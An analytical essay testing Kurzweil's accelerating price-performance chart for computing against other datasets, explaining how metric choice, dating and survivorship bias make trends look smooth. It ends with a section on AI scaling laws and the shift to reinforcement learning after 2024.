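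In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2% a year, so under the model, spending on computing must also have grown by 1.2% a year. The appendix puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that growth rate, the world would have spent nearly $280 billion on computing in 1900, but according to Nordhaus, people had built only about 8,200 calculating machines by then. Actual spending must have grown far faster. Kurzweil could let knowledge respond less strongly to spending, but he would then have to choose another number to fit the curve.

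The appendix also derives a double exponential from the growing value of a network as more people join it. If two unrelated mechanisms produce the same shape, a good fit can't show which of them is at work, or whether either is.

### What counts as one calculation

Kurzweil's chart is a case of stitching, since the metric stays the same while the technology changes. The kind of machine changes too, from a device for counting punched cards to a general-purpose personal computer. The stitching is sound if "a calculation" means the same thing throughout, but it hardly does for the oldest machines. The census tabulator could only add one to a counter. It processed 0.53 cards a second in a government test in 1889, and an analyst has to decide how many calculations per second that equals.

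Nordhaus, whose study covers 253 devices, describes how he made such decisions. One unit of his scale is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For machines up to about 1944 he mostly used the time for an addition, and if a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed that its operator added repeatedly. For later computers he used instructions per second or formulas that combine several features, and for recent ones benchmark suites such as SPEC. One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

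power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8).

The score gives addition time seven times the weight of multiplication time, and it depends far more on speed than on memory. Halving both times doubles the score, but doubling the memory of a 32-bit machine that has about a million units raises it by only 2%.

Early scores also depend on who operated the machine. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator in Japan needed 120 seconds with an electric calculator. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was four and a half times as fast as someone working by hand, but that a user with the lowest Japanese abacus licence was only about 10% faster. Published estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three.

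### The most cost-effective machine of each date

Kurzweil chooses the most cost-effective machine of each date. This choice suits a claim about what technology makes possible, but it leaves out the computers that most people used. It also ignores the size of the purchase, so a mainframe costing millions gets a score per $1,000 although nobody could buy $1,000 worth of one. The best of 200 models will usually be further above the average than the best of five, so the best score tends to rise as the market grows, even if typical machines don't improve.

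The 2001 essay describes the sample differently, as 49 "famous" calculators and computers. Famous machines are often cost-effective, but not always, and a wartime code-breaking machine never had a market price.

### The IBM 7090 and the Analytical Engine

Tuomi, who also disputed Kurzweil's transistor counts, challenged two entries in the data. He questioned the price Kurzweil used for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe, and objected to the entry for the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable mechanical computer, which Kurzweil dated to 1900. Babbage died in 1871 without building it, so the entry has neither a measured speed nor a real price, and the date is wrong.

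Kurzweil replied that removing both entries leaves the trend intact, and the arithmetic supports him. If 49 machines are spread evenly over the century and the one dated 1900 is wrong by a factor of ten, correcting it changes the slope of a fitted straight line by less than 1%. A tenfold error in the middle of the period, where the IBM 7090 falls, barely affects the slope and shifts the line's level by about 5%. Kurzweil's three-year doubling is also counted from 1910, so it doesn't depend on an entry dated 1900.

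But the same would be true of almost any two machines, because the total rise is so large. The test is strong evidence that computing improved exponentially, but very weak evidence that the growth rate rose smoothly. The few machines at the early end affect the bend much more than the average slope. Rieber and a co-author could not find Kurzweil's data sources for a later version of the chart, which runs to 2010, or determine whether he had adjusted for inflation.

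They also found that the two men meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi used the word strictly, for a constant rate of growth, and Kurzweil used it loosely. Kurzweil accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear, which Tuomi had not claimed. As evidence against linear progress, Kurzweil compared a computer he used at MIT in 1967, which ran a quarter of a million instructions a second and cost several million dollars, with a recent $2,000 computer that ran a billion. If "several million" means three million, price-performance rose six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling about every 19 months before any adjustment for inflation. That growth isn't linear, but it is slower than Kurzweil's own pace of one doubling a year.

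### Nordhaus's series

A better test is whether someone else's data bend in the same way. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) summarises an early version of Nordhaus's work, from 2001, in which price-performance improved by an average of 55% a year after 1940, doubling every 19 months. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, a doubling time of more than two and a half years, and about 80% a year after 1980, a doubling time of 14 months. Kurzweil's account implies that growth should have been faster in the 1970s than in the 1950s.

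The table converts the rates of decline in the cost of computing from Nordhaus's 2007 study into halving times. Each rate compares the median device of one period with the median device of the next. The last column gives the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula at the start of the later period.

| Periods compared | Nordhaus: cost halves every | Kurzweil's formula: doubling every |
|---|---|---|
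| Late 19th century to 1900–1939 | 63 years | 4.1 years |
| 1900–1939 to 1940s | 13 years | 2.5 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Distinct periods fit Nordhaus's series better than a smooth curve of either kind. Progress was very slow until the Second World War, fast for two decades, slower in the 1970s and then faster than ever. He places the first break at 1944, though the data don't rule out neighbouring years, and finds a second acceleration from 1985.

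The largest disagreement is about the years before 1944. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, put the gain over the whole century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten. At Kurzweil's rate from 1910, a doubling every three years, a tenfold gain takes ten years. According to AI Impacts, price-performance in Rieber's data doubled about every six years before the 1940s, which is faster than Nordhaus found but half Kurzweil's pace.

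Some of the difference arises because Kurzweil takes the best machines and Nordhaus the median. But even the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. Nordhaus warns that his estimates before 1945 may contain large errors. He found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considers both the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12.

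His break also falls in the year he switched from addition time to broader measures, so the change of metric might have created it. Another of his series suggests it did not, because the median device's speed rose from 0.75 operating cycles a second in 1900–1939 to 25,000 in the 1940s. Electronics caused that jump, however one defines a calculation.

The slow growth in the 1970s is less certain, because Nordhaus changed measures around then as well. One of his main formulas covers machines only up to 1972, and the first of his modern benchmarks starts in 1984. However, AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), using a dataset compiled by John McCallum, also found a slowdown, in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by an acceleration. Their result is largely independent of Nordhaus's 2001 figures, which rely heavily on Moravec's data, although Nordhaus's 2007 study uses McCallum's data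 too.

A long flat stretch followed by a steep one looks much like a gentle upward curve if a chart has few points near where the two meet. This probably explains most of the bend Kurzweil saw. His formula describes the century better than a single straight line would, since growth was faster after 1985 than before 1940. But it goes wrong as a forecasting tool because it turns one big step and a later acceleration into a rule that growth must always speed up.

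### From processors to graphics chips

In a recent extension of Kurzweil's chart into the 2020s, the latest points are all Nvidia GPUs. This follows his rule if GPUs perform the most calculations per dollar. But GPUs are fast only on work that divides into many parallel pieces. A vacuum-tube computer could take over everything a relay machine did, whereas a GPU can't run most programs written for ordinary processors at anywhere near its own rated speed.

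Coyle and Hampton tracked the cost of both kinds of chip and combined the two costs. They had no data on how much computing people did on each, so they tried three assumptions about the share done on GPUs, starting in 2006. Their published "percent" rates are changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost, so a rate of 8% means the cost fell 17% a year. The table converts these rates to halving times.

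| Cost of computing | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| GPUs (from 2006) | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Combined, GPU share reaching 5% | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| Combined, GPU share as in the TOP500, reaching 45% | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| Combined, GPU share reaching 50% | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

The same prices and speeds therefore give halving times from under four years to 16 years, depending on how much work people are assumed to have moved to GPUs. Kurzweil's rule is equivalent to assuming that all work moves to GPUs as soon as they become the best value. The 21-year figure for ordinary processors is very approximate, because it is an average over four SPEC scores, one of which implies that computing got more expensive after 2015.

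Both kinds of chip also improved more slowly after 2015. No mix of the two gives the accelerating growth that Kurzweil's formula requires. By 2022 the formula's doubling time is under a year, about a quarter of what Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs alone.

### Tenfold or a thousandfold by 2030

A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), argues for trusting the curve anyway. It adds one new point to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which cost $270 and does 21.4 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. The post judges the card on trend and fits a faster-than-exponential curve by eye, with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. An ordinary exponential would make computing about ten times cheaper by 2030, while the fitted curve would make it closer to a thousand times cheaper.

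A tenfold gain in seven years is a doubling every 2.1 years. The thousandfold figure is less precise. Kurzweil's published formula, which has nearly the same doubling time in 2023, gives a gain of about 260-fold over those seven years. The author called the thousandfold figure rough and guessed in a comment that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

The post mainly argues that estimates of two to three years come from short windows that cover only one technology, usually GPUs, and so leave out the switch to the next one. This is a fair point about S-curves, since nobody looking only at late vacuum-tube machines would have predicted the microprocessor. But the argument requires a successor technology, and the author says he doesn't know what would deliver the gain.

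Kurzweil also claims that anyone who made ten-year forecasts with an ordinary exponential in the past century would have been consistently wrong. He implies that the forecasts would have been too low, but in recent decades they would have been too high. In 2005, extending Coyle and Hampton's rate for ordinary processors from the previous five years would have given a forecast of about a 90-fold gain by 2015. The actual gain was about eightfold. For GPUs, a 2015 forecast based on the previous nine years would have been a tenfold gain by 2022, but the actual gain was nearly fourfold.

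One reply to the post, from an AI researcher who used to design chips, makes the same point using Wikipedia's list of cheap hardware. A hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. These correspond to doubling times of about 11, 16 and 20 months, so growth was slowing but still fast. AI Impacts had called an earlier version of the list dubious because its 2015 figure was less than a tenth of the prices AI Impacts found. If that entry was wrong, it could have distorted the middle of the series, but the two ends would still show a slowdown.

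Other commenters raised physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The author answered that the metric is price-performance, which can improve through lower prices even if chips get no faster. One commenter cited a report that profit makes up 80% to 90% of the price of Nvidia's H100, so selling it at cost would cut the price five- to tenfold. That could happen only once. AMD, whose card is the best value on the chart, couldn't cut prices much this way, because it made an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023.

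The comparison also depends on low-precision speed figures. The post's price table labels some 32-bit speeds as 8-bit ones and ranks Nvidia's RTX 4090 last. With the 8-bit speed that a commenter quotes, the card does eight times as many calculations per dollar and moves to first place.

### The formula after 2000

Kurzweil's formula gives a definite prediction for every year, so it can be compared with later machines. The figures for 2000 and 2014 below are AI Impacts' readings of Rieber's data on instructions per second. The 2003 computer is the one Kurzweil mentioned to Tuomi, and the 2023 entry is the RX 7600's performance in 32-bit arithmetic.

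| Year | Formula, calculations per second per $1,000 | Actual | Shortfall | Year in which the formula gives the actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 0.2 billion | 13-fold | 1995 |
| 2003 | 15 billion | 0.5 billion | 29-fold | 1997 |
| 2014 | 16 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 26-fold | 2009 |
| 2023 | 11,000 trillion | 80 trillion | 135-fold | 2016 |

The formula was already too high in 2000, possibly because Kurzweil changed the metric. In a note to the 2001 essay, he disclosed that from 2000 onwards he assumed the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations. He equated the factor of 100 with about six years of progress, which is close to the lag in the table. Even though he disclosed it, the change undermines the chart's appeal, which is that the metric stays the same throughout.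 The formula has no jump in 2000, so it isn't clear how he applied the discount.

From 2000 to 2014, growth was close to the formula's prediction, with price-performance rising about 3,000-fold against a predicted 6,500-fold. Those data measure instructions on ordinary processors, and AI Impacts noticed that the data dropped sharply in the last few years. It also found that from about 2011 to 2017 the cheapest hardware improved at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That is a doubling every three to five years, compared with about one year in the formula.

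The table shows another 126-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, a doubling every 15 months, but most of this apparent recovery comes from stitching. At Coyle and Hampton's rate for GPUs after 2015, nine years bring a gain of only about fivefold. The remaining factor of more than 20 comes roughly from switching from an ordinary processor, rated in instructions, to a GPU, rated in peak arithmetic speed. Buyers whose work suits GPUs do benefit from the switch, but they can make it only once.

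Kurzweil's most quoted forecast is that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023. In 2001 he put that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he lowered it to 10¹⁶ but kept the date, which matters little because his formula reaches the two levels within a year of each other. He estimated that simulating the brain in finer detail would need about 10¹⁹, so the date depends heavily on the level of detail chosen, which is unrelated to hardware.

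Measured against the lower figure, the RX 7600 fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 125. The RTX 4090 in 8-bit arithmetic, arguably closer to the simple calculations Kurzweil had in mind, fell short by a factor of 24. If price-performance doubles every two to three years, $1,000 will first buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second sometime between about 2032 and 2037 in 8-bit arithmetic, and between about 2037 and 2044 in 32-bit.

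## How choosing measures and data points afterwards makes trends look smooth

Kurzweil could remove two doubtful machines from his chart without disturbing the trend, because a rise of many orders of magnitude stays visible despite large errors in the data. It also stays visible under many different choices about what to plot. Anyone who draws a technology trend has to choose a metric, decide which products to include, date each one and pick the years to fit. Post hoc selection means making those choices after seeing which of them fit the trend. An analyst can do this honestly, for example by deciding that a ragged chart must mean the metric was wrong and trying another.

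### Metric, data points, dates and period

Switching metrics can turn two unsteady trends into one steady trend. Tuomi quotes price indexes for memory chips and for desktop computers, and their histories run in opposite directions.

| Price index | Earlier years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | −41% a year, halving in 16 months (1974–79) | −19% a year, halving in 39 months (1991–96) |
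| Desktop computers | −18% a year, halving in 42 months (1976–89) | −41% a year, halving in 16 months (1994–99) |

Memory chip prices in the 1970s and desktop computer prices in the late 1990s both halved every 16 months, so quoting this pair makes the pace look constant over a quarter-century. Swapping the two products also makes it look constant, but with a halving time of about 40 months. All four figures are correct, yet the price decline slowed for memory chips and sped up for desktop computers, each by a factor of about two and a half.

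The choice of data points affected two earlier cases. Moore left out chips that fell well short of what factories could make, and Kurzweil plotted the most cost-effective machine of each date. Plotting only new products is a less obvious kind of selection. Suppose the best product on the market improves fourfold every four years and doesn't change in between. A chart of launches puts every point on a line that doubles every two years. A chart with a point for every year shows a staircase, and just before each launch the best product is almost a factor of four below the line. When a product is late, the launch chart has no newer point, so a stall looks like missing data.

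The choice of dates matters just as much. Tuomi's 16-kilobit memory chip can be dated by its launch or by its peak in shipments, seven years later. If that lag is the same for every chip, dating them all by peak shipments instead of launch shifts the trend line sideways without changing its slope. Dating some chips by launch and others by peak shipments changes the slope. The table shows this for two chips that are ten doublings apart and first went on sale 20 years apart, assuming that shipments of each peaked seven years after launch.

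| Date given to the older chip | Date given to the newer chip | Years between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Availability | 20 | 24 months |
| Peak shipments | Peak shipments | 20 | 24 months |
| Availability | Peak shipments | 27 | 32 months |
| Peak shipments | Availability | 13 | 16 months |

The mixture in the last row makes recent progress look faster than it was. It is also the easiest to produce by accident, because shipments of the newest chip haven't peaked yet and its launch is the only date available. Dating a product by its announcement is worse. Intel announced its Itanium processor in 1994, planned to sell it from late 1997 and delivered it in 2001, so a chart based on announcements would place it seven years early. The industry's roadmap separates four stages of a chip: demonstration, first samples, volume production and lowest cost. For the one-gigabit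 memory chip, the first three were 1997, 1999 and (as then expected) 2003. Tuomi notes that most graphs of Moore's law don't say which date they use.

The period to fit is the easiest choice to abuse, particularly when an analyst counts doublings between two endpoints. Suppose a metric doubles every two years, but the first product is a factor of two below the trend line and the last is a factor of two above it. Over 10 years, the analyst counts seven doublings instead of five and gets a doubling time of 17 months. Over 40 years, with the same deviations, the analyst counts 22 doublings instead of 20 and gets 22 months. Longer periods make the average rate less sensitive to the endpoints, but they also hide slow stretches in the middle.

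### How often some metric fits by chance

Suppose a technology has slowed, and an analyst has ten independent metrics for it, each with a 20% chance of keeping its old rate anyway. The chance that all ten slow down is 0.8^10, or 11%, so the chance that at least one keeps its old rate is 89%. If each metric had only a 5% chance, that figure would still be 40%.

This makes a surviving metric very weak evidence that the technology as a whole kept its pace. Some metric would almost certainly have kept the old rate if the technology had kept its pace, but one would also have done so 89% of the time if the technology had slowed. Finding such a metric is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely in the first case as in the second. If the analyst had named a single metric beforehand, its survival would have been five times as likely in the first case as in the second, assuming that this metric was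 certain to keep its rate if the technology kept its pace.

Real metrics are correlated because smaller transistors improve several of them together. This leaves fewer separate chances to find a smooth trend, as the table shows for ten metrics that move in groups.

| How the ten metrics move | Chance that at least one keeps the old rate after a slowdown | How much likelier a survivor is if there was no slowdown |
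|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89% | 1.1 times |
| In five pairs | 67% | 1.5 times |
| In two groups of five | 36% | 2.8 times |
| All together | 20% | 5 times |

So choosing among ten closely related metrics distorts a trend much less than choosing among ten unrelated ones. But the correlation can change. Transistor counts and clock rates rose together until Dennard scaling ended, and then only the counts kept rising. People need a substitute metric just when the old trend breaks, so the earlier correlation does little to limit this distortion.

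Some choices of measure give similar results. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made, while the generalized form of Moore's law relates it to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both laws and finds that their errors have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. A forecaster who tries both laws and reports the better one therefore has only a slightly better chance of success than one who tries a single law.

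### Laws that broke and technologies that vanished

Survivorship bias arises when people examine only the trends that lasted. Suppose there are 100 technology trends, and each has an even chance of keeping its pace through any given decade. After 40 years, about six remain, and each still has only an even chance of lasting another decade. Someone who has heard of only those six will greatly overestimate their chance of continuing.

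That example assumes that all trends are equally fragile, which is probably too pessimistic. If half of them have a 90% chance of surviving each decade and the other half have a 50% chance, about 36 of the 100 last 40 years, and 33 of those are from the first half. A survivor then has an 87% chance of lasting another decade. A long record is therefore evidence that a trend will continue, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many trends there were at the start and how they failed, which lists of famous laws leave out.

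The way people name laws makes the bias worse. Moore wrote in 1995 that his law had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that "approximates a straight line" on a logarithmic chart. If people give the name only to straight trends, it is unsurprising that everything called Moore's law is straight.

Kryder's law tracks a single measure, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. It is named after Mark Kryder, who was chief technology officer of the disk-drive maker Seagate. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) quotes the law as a 1,000-fold increase every 10.5 years, which is a doubling every 13 months. It also cites a growth rate of 60% a year for the same quantity, which is a doubling every 18 months. Over a decade, the faster rate gives a 720-fold gain and the slower one 110-fold. A law with such a vague rate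 is hard to break at first, because either pace counts as success.

Growth in disk density has since slowed so much that neither version holds. Seagate introduced drives with one terabyte per disk platter in 2011 and with about three terabytes in 2024. The platters are nearly the same size, so density roughly tripled in 13 years, doubling about every eight years. At 60% a year it would have risen about 450-fold. Rieber's review found that hard-drive capacity per dollar also stalled after 2011. Moore's law had similar trouble, but people had already shifted its meaning from cost to complexity, density and performance. Kryder's law still refers to density, so the slowdown is easy to see.

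Technologies that never took over are even easier to forget, because a history that works backwards from the winners leaves them out. Moore's 1975 graph included a charge-coupled memory, but his 1995 review covers only DRAMs and processors.

In the late 1950s, nobody could have known whether nuclear power or solar cells would belong on a chart of exponential progress. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares the two. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite carried solar cells in 1958. Between 1956 and 2013, the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of more than 2,000. Electricity from nuclear plants generally became two to three times more expensive, and for decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

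### Studies that chose the metric first

To avoid both biases, researchers can fix the metric and the sample before looking at the results, then test the trend on years not used to fit it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors. Their metric was always the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting the formula only to earlier data, forecasting the following years and comparing the forecast with what happened.

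Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues explain that the two are hard to separate because production of nearly every technology in their data grew roughly exponentially, so costs that fell with total production also fell steadily with time. Solar module prices, for example, fell about 10% a year while production doubled about every three years, so each doubling came with a price cut of about 26%. Both laws fit the same history, and distinguishing them would require a technology whose production stopped growing exponentially.

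A formula by Nordhaus that combines the two laws fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on later years, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A trend line adjusted until it passes through the old points can fail in the same way. Nagy and colleagues reported the failure, so readers can see how many formulas they tried.

Even the good formulas gave only rough forecasts. Using data up to 2009, their method forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is about a factor of two after 11 years and a factor of five after 21.

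Farmer and Lafond went on to ask how fast such errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost falls by the same average percentage every year but each year also brings a random shock that never washes out. A forecast extends the average change of the last m years. If τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

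τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the average rate. For a forecast ten years ahead based on the last five changes, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Using the last 16 changes lowers it to about 16, because the estimate of the rate is much better. Farmer and Lafond found in the data that errors fell as the window grew, with 16 years the best of the lengths they tried. A short recent window is therefore a poor guide to the next decade, though someone who wants to show that a trend has sped up or held steady may be tempted to use one.

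They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Forecasts had no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast, although far fewer of the data series are long enough to test this.

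Farmer and Lafond's data show how much deviation from a trend is normal. The price of hard-drive storage fell 44% a year on average over 20 years. Extending that for a decade gives a price about 330 times lower. With their correction for runs of good and bad years, the typical error is a factor of about five, so a price anywhere from 60 to 1,800 times lower would not be unusual. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so for the fastest ones, a claim that the trend held means little unless the speaker says how far off the points could have been before the trend counted as broken.

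### Steps, S-curves and function-based metrics

Sood and colleagues measured performance instead of cost for 26 technologies in six markets. They chose one metric per market, the quality on which rival technologies mainly competed. For lighting it was lumens per watt, for car batteries watt-hours per kilogram and for desktop memory bytes per square inch. They recorded the best product on sale each year, then held back the last five years of data to test several models' predictions. One technology had a single data point, which left 25.

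Moore's law and Kryder's law did not generalize, even across all the technologies in a single market. Sood and colleagues' own model, Step And Wait, predicted more accurately than the Gompertz and Bass models, two standard S-curves. In Step And Wait, performance jumps, stays flat for a while and jumps again. The size of each jump and the length of each wait depend on the technology's history and on how many rivals it has.

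Part of this advantage may come from how they built the data. A series that records the best product so far has to be flat between records, and when a year was missing, they assumed no change if a later source confirmed it. Both rules favour a model with flat stretches. Still, the result agrees with Burg and Ausubel's finding that transistor density grew in bursts. A smooth exponential that describes decades well may be a poor way to forecast the next five years.

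Fixing a single metric per market in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it can undercount progress when a new technology is better in a way the metric doesn't measure. Sood and colleagues point out that makers of the older tube monitors competed mainly on resolution, while flat-panel monitors brought a new advantage, compactness. A study that measures only pixels per square inch leaves out the main reason people switched to flat panels.

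One response is to define the metric by function instead of by device. Koh and Magee did this for information technology in 2006 and for energy technology in 2008. Their functions included storing, moving and transforming information, and a measure of storage can cover both punched cards and hard drives. Farmer and Lafond count Koh and Magee among the researchers who proposed that exponential improvement is common far beyond computing, though usually much slower. Researchers must still choose how to measure each function, and information stored per dollar can improve at a different rate from information stored per cubic centimetre.

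Survivorship bias affects all these samples to some degree. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They judged improvement over each technology's whole history, so they removed cases that a forecaster at the time couldn't have ruled out. Some of these might have become cheaper for a few years and then stalled, which would have made the forecasts look worse. Farmer and Lafond report that adding or removing data doesn't change their basic results, which is reassuring but doesn't make the sample representative.

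Nagy and colleagues used all the data they could find, so they didn't select for success directly. But they required at least ten consecutive years of prices and production figures in the same unit, and products that fail within a few years rarely have such a record. This rule also excludes any technology whose unit changed, so the study can't show how well forecasts hold up when the metric changes. Sood and colleagues chose markets with long histories and counted only products that went on sale. Their sample probably includes more technologies that lost to rivals, because it covers several competing technologies in each market.

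### How price statisticians link series

Price statisticians can't avoid changes of product, so they link the old series to the new one instead of simply switching. If both series have a value in the same period, the statistician calculates

link factor = old series / new series in the shared period

and multiplies every later value of the new series by it. In this invented example, the old metric doubles every year, the new one grows about 30% a year, and both have a value for year 3.

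| Year | Old metric | New metric | Switched without a link | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | – | 13 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 5 | – | 17 | 17 | 6.8 |

The link factor is 0.4. Without it, the series rises 17-fold in four years, slightly more than doubling every year when judged by its endpoints, and the trend seems to continue. With it, the series rises 6.8-fold and clearly slows after year 3. Most of the apparent continuation came from a one-time difference in scale.

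Linking treats the whole gap between 4 and 10 as a difference in measurement. If the new product was really two and a half times as good on the day it replaced the old one, the link leaves that improvement out of the trend. Matched-model indexes have this weakness, which hedonic indexes try to correct. The choice of method can greatly change the result. Tuomi reports a comparison of price indexes for personal computers from 1995 to 1999 in which some methods show rising prices and others show a fall of more than 30% a year.

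Benchmarks need the same treatment, because they lose their value when people optimize for them. The makers of SPEC revised their suite in 1992 partly because computer manufacturers had tuned their compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) to the tests, so some tests mainly measured that tuning rather than the processor. They deliberately made the new versions incompatible with the old ones. Keeping the old suite would have rewarded the tuning, but replacing it without linking the old and new scores would have left two separate trends that anyone could join however they liked.

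### Testing a claimed continuation

Someone who says that a trend continued should be able to show that they chose the metric before the results came in. The same applies to the kind of product, the dating rule and the starting year, since each can change the rate. AMD's laptop goal is a good example, because the company announced the metric and the 2020 target in 2014. A dated paper or forecast can also serve as proof. Moore's 1975 speech qualifies for the years after 1975, but not for the decade before, because he introduced the new metric together with the old data.

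The new metric also has to pass the overlap test, which the typical-use efficiency metric behind AMD's laptop goal fails. Two metrics can pass the test and diverge later, so the analyst has to keep measuring the old one even if nobody in the industry still cares about it.

An analyst who tries ten metrics and finds only one that continues the trend can report the same headline as an analyst who tries a single metric and finds that it does. By the arithmetic above, the odds that the trend really continued are about 1.1 to 1 in the first case and 5 to 1 in the second. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the analyst lists the rejected metrics and their growth rates. Koomey and Naffziger met this standard by publishing the growth rates of both peak and typical-use efficiency.

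Finally, the claim needs a stated margin beyond which it has failed. "Doubling about every two years" could mean every 20 months or every 28, and over two decades the total growth at those rates differs by a factor of more than ten. An analyst can use Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors to set a margin for each technology, so that a fivefold miss after ten years counts as ordinary for hard drives but as a break in the trend for a steadier technology. Without a margin, almost any result can be called a continuation of the trend, including either of the two rates given for Kryder's law.

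## What AI developers scaled before and after reasoning models

When AI developers say that scaling continued after 2024, they combine two relationships that use different metrics. The older one comes from pretraining and uses the model's loss, or error, in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The model's overall loss is the average of these losses over a test text.

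Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss L falls as a power of C, the amount of calculation, or compute, used for training:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and 100 times lowers it by 21%. Halving it takes about a million times as much. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, though Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero. It also assumes that the developer has enough text and chooses the best model size for the compute.

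Like Wright's law and unlike Moore's law, this law relates a result to an input rather than to time, so it produces a trend over time only if developers keep increasing the input. If they used five times as much compute every year, the loss would fall by about 8% a year and take nearly nine years to halve.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into useful ability, because the average weights every token equally. Suppose a model reads a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem, and the probability it gives to the one token with the final answer rises from 1% to 50%. The loss for that token falls by 3.9, but the average for the passage falls by only 0.004, or 0.2% if it was 2 before. Anyone who wanted the answer would notice a large improvement. To predict an exam score from the law, a forecaster must separately measure the relationship between loss and exam scores.

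### The reports of late 2024

In late 2024 several news organisations reported that the gains from pretraining were shrinking. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes The Information's report that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed worse than expected for its size and cost, according to anonymous insiders cited in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*.

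None of this shows that the power law had failed. The reports were about the quality of the models, not their loss, and the law predicts only a small improvement from each doubling. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball et al., 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, also disputed the story about Anthropic. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as its scale implied, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

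The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tested the law on GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. He fitted benchmark scores against compute for eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. This is useful evidence, but GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and better training methods in that time should have put it clearly above a line based on compute alone.

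Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that the scaling-up of pretraining compute had "stalled out". Developers can stop adding compute while the scaling law still holds, because the next 11% improvement takes ten times as much compute. They may also run short of text, in which case the law no longer applies because it assumes they have enough.

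### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers turned to reinforcement learning (RL) on problems that a program can mark, such as maths questions with known answers or code with tests:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with a long chain of intermediate steps.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
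3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the rewarded ones.

Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) gives it one score for a whole attempt. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per calculation. However, RL directly rewards correct answers.

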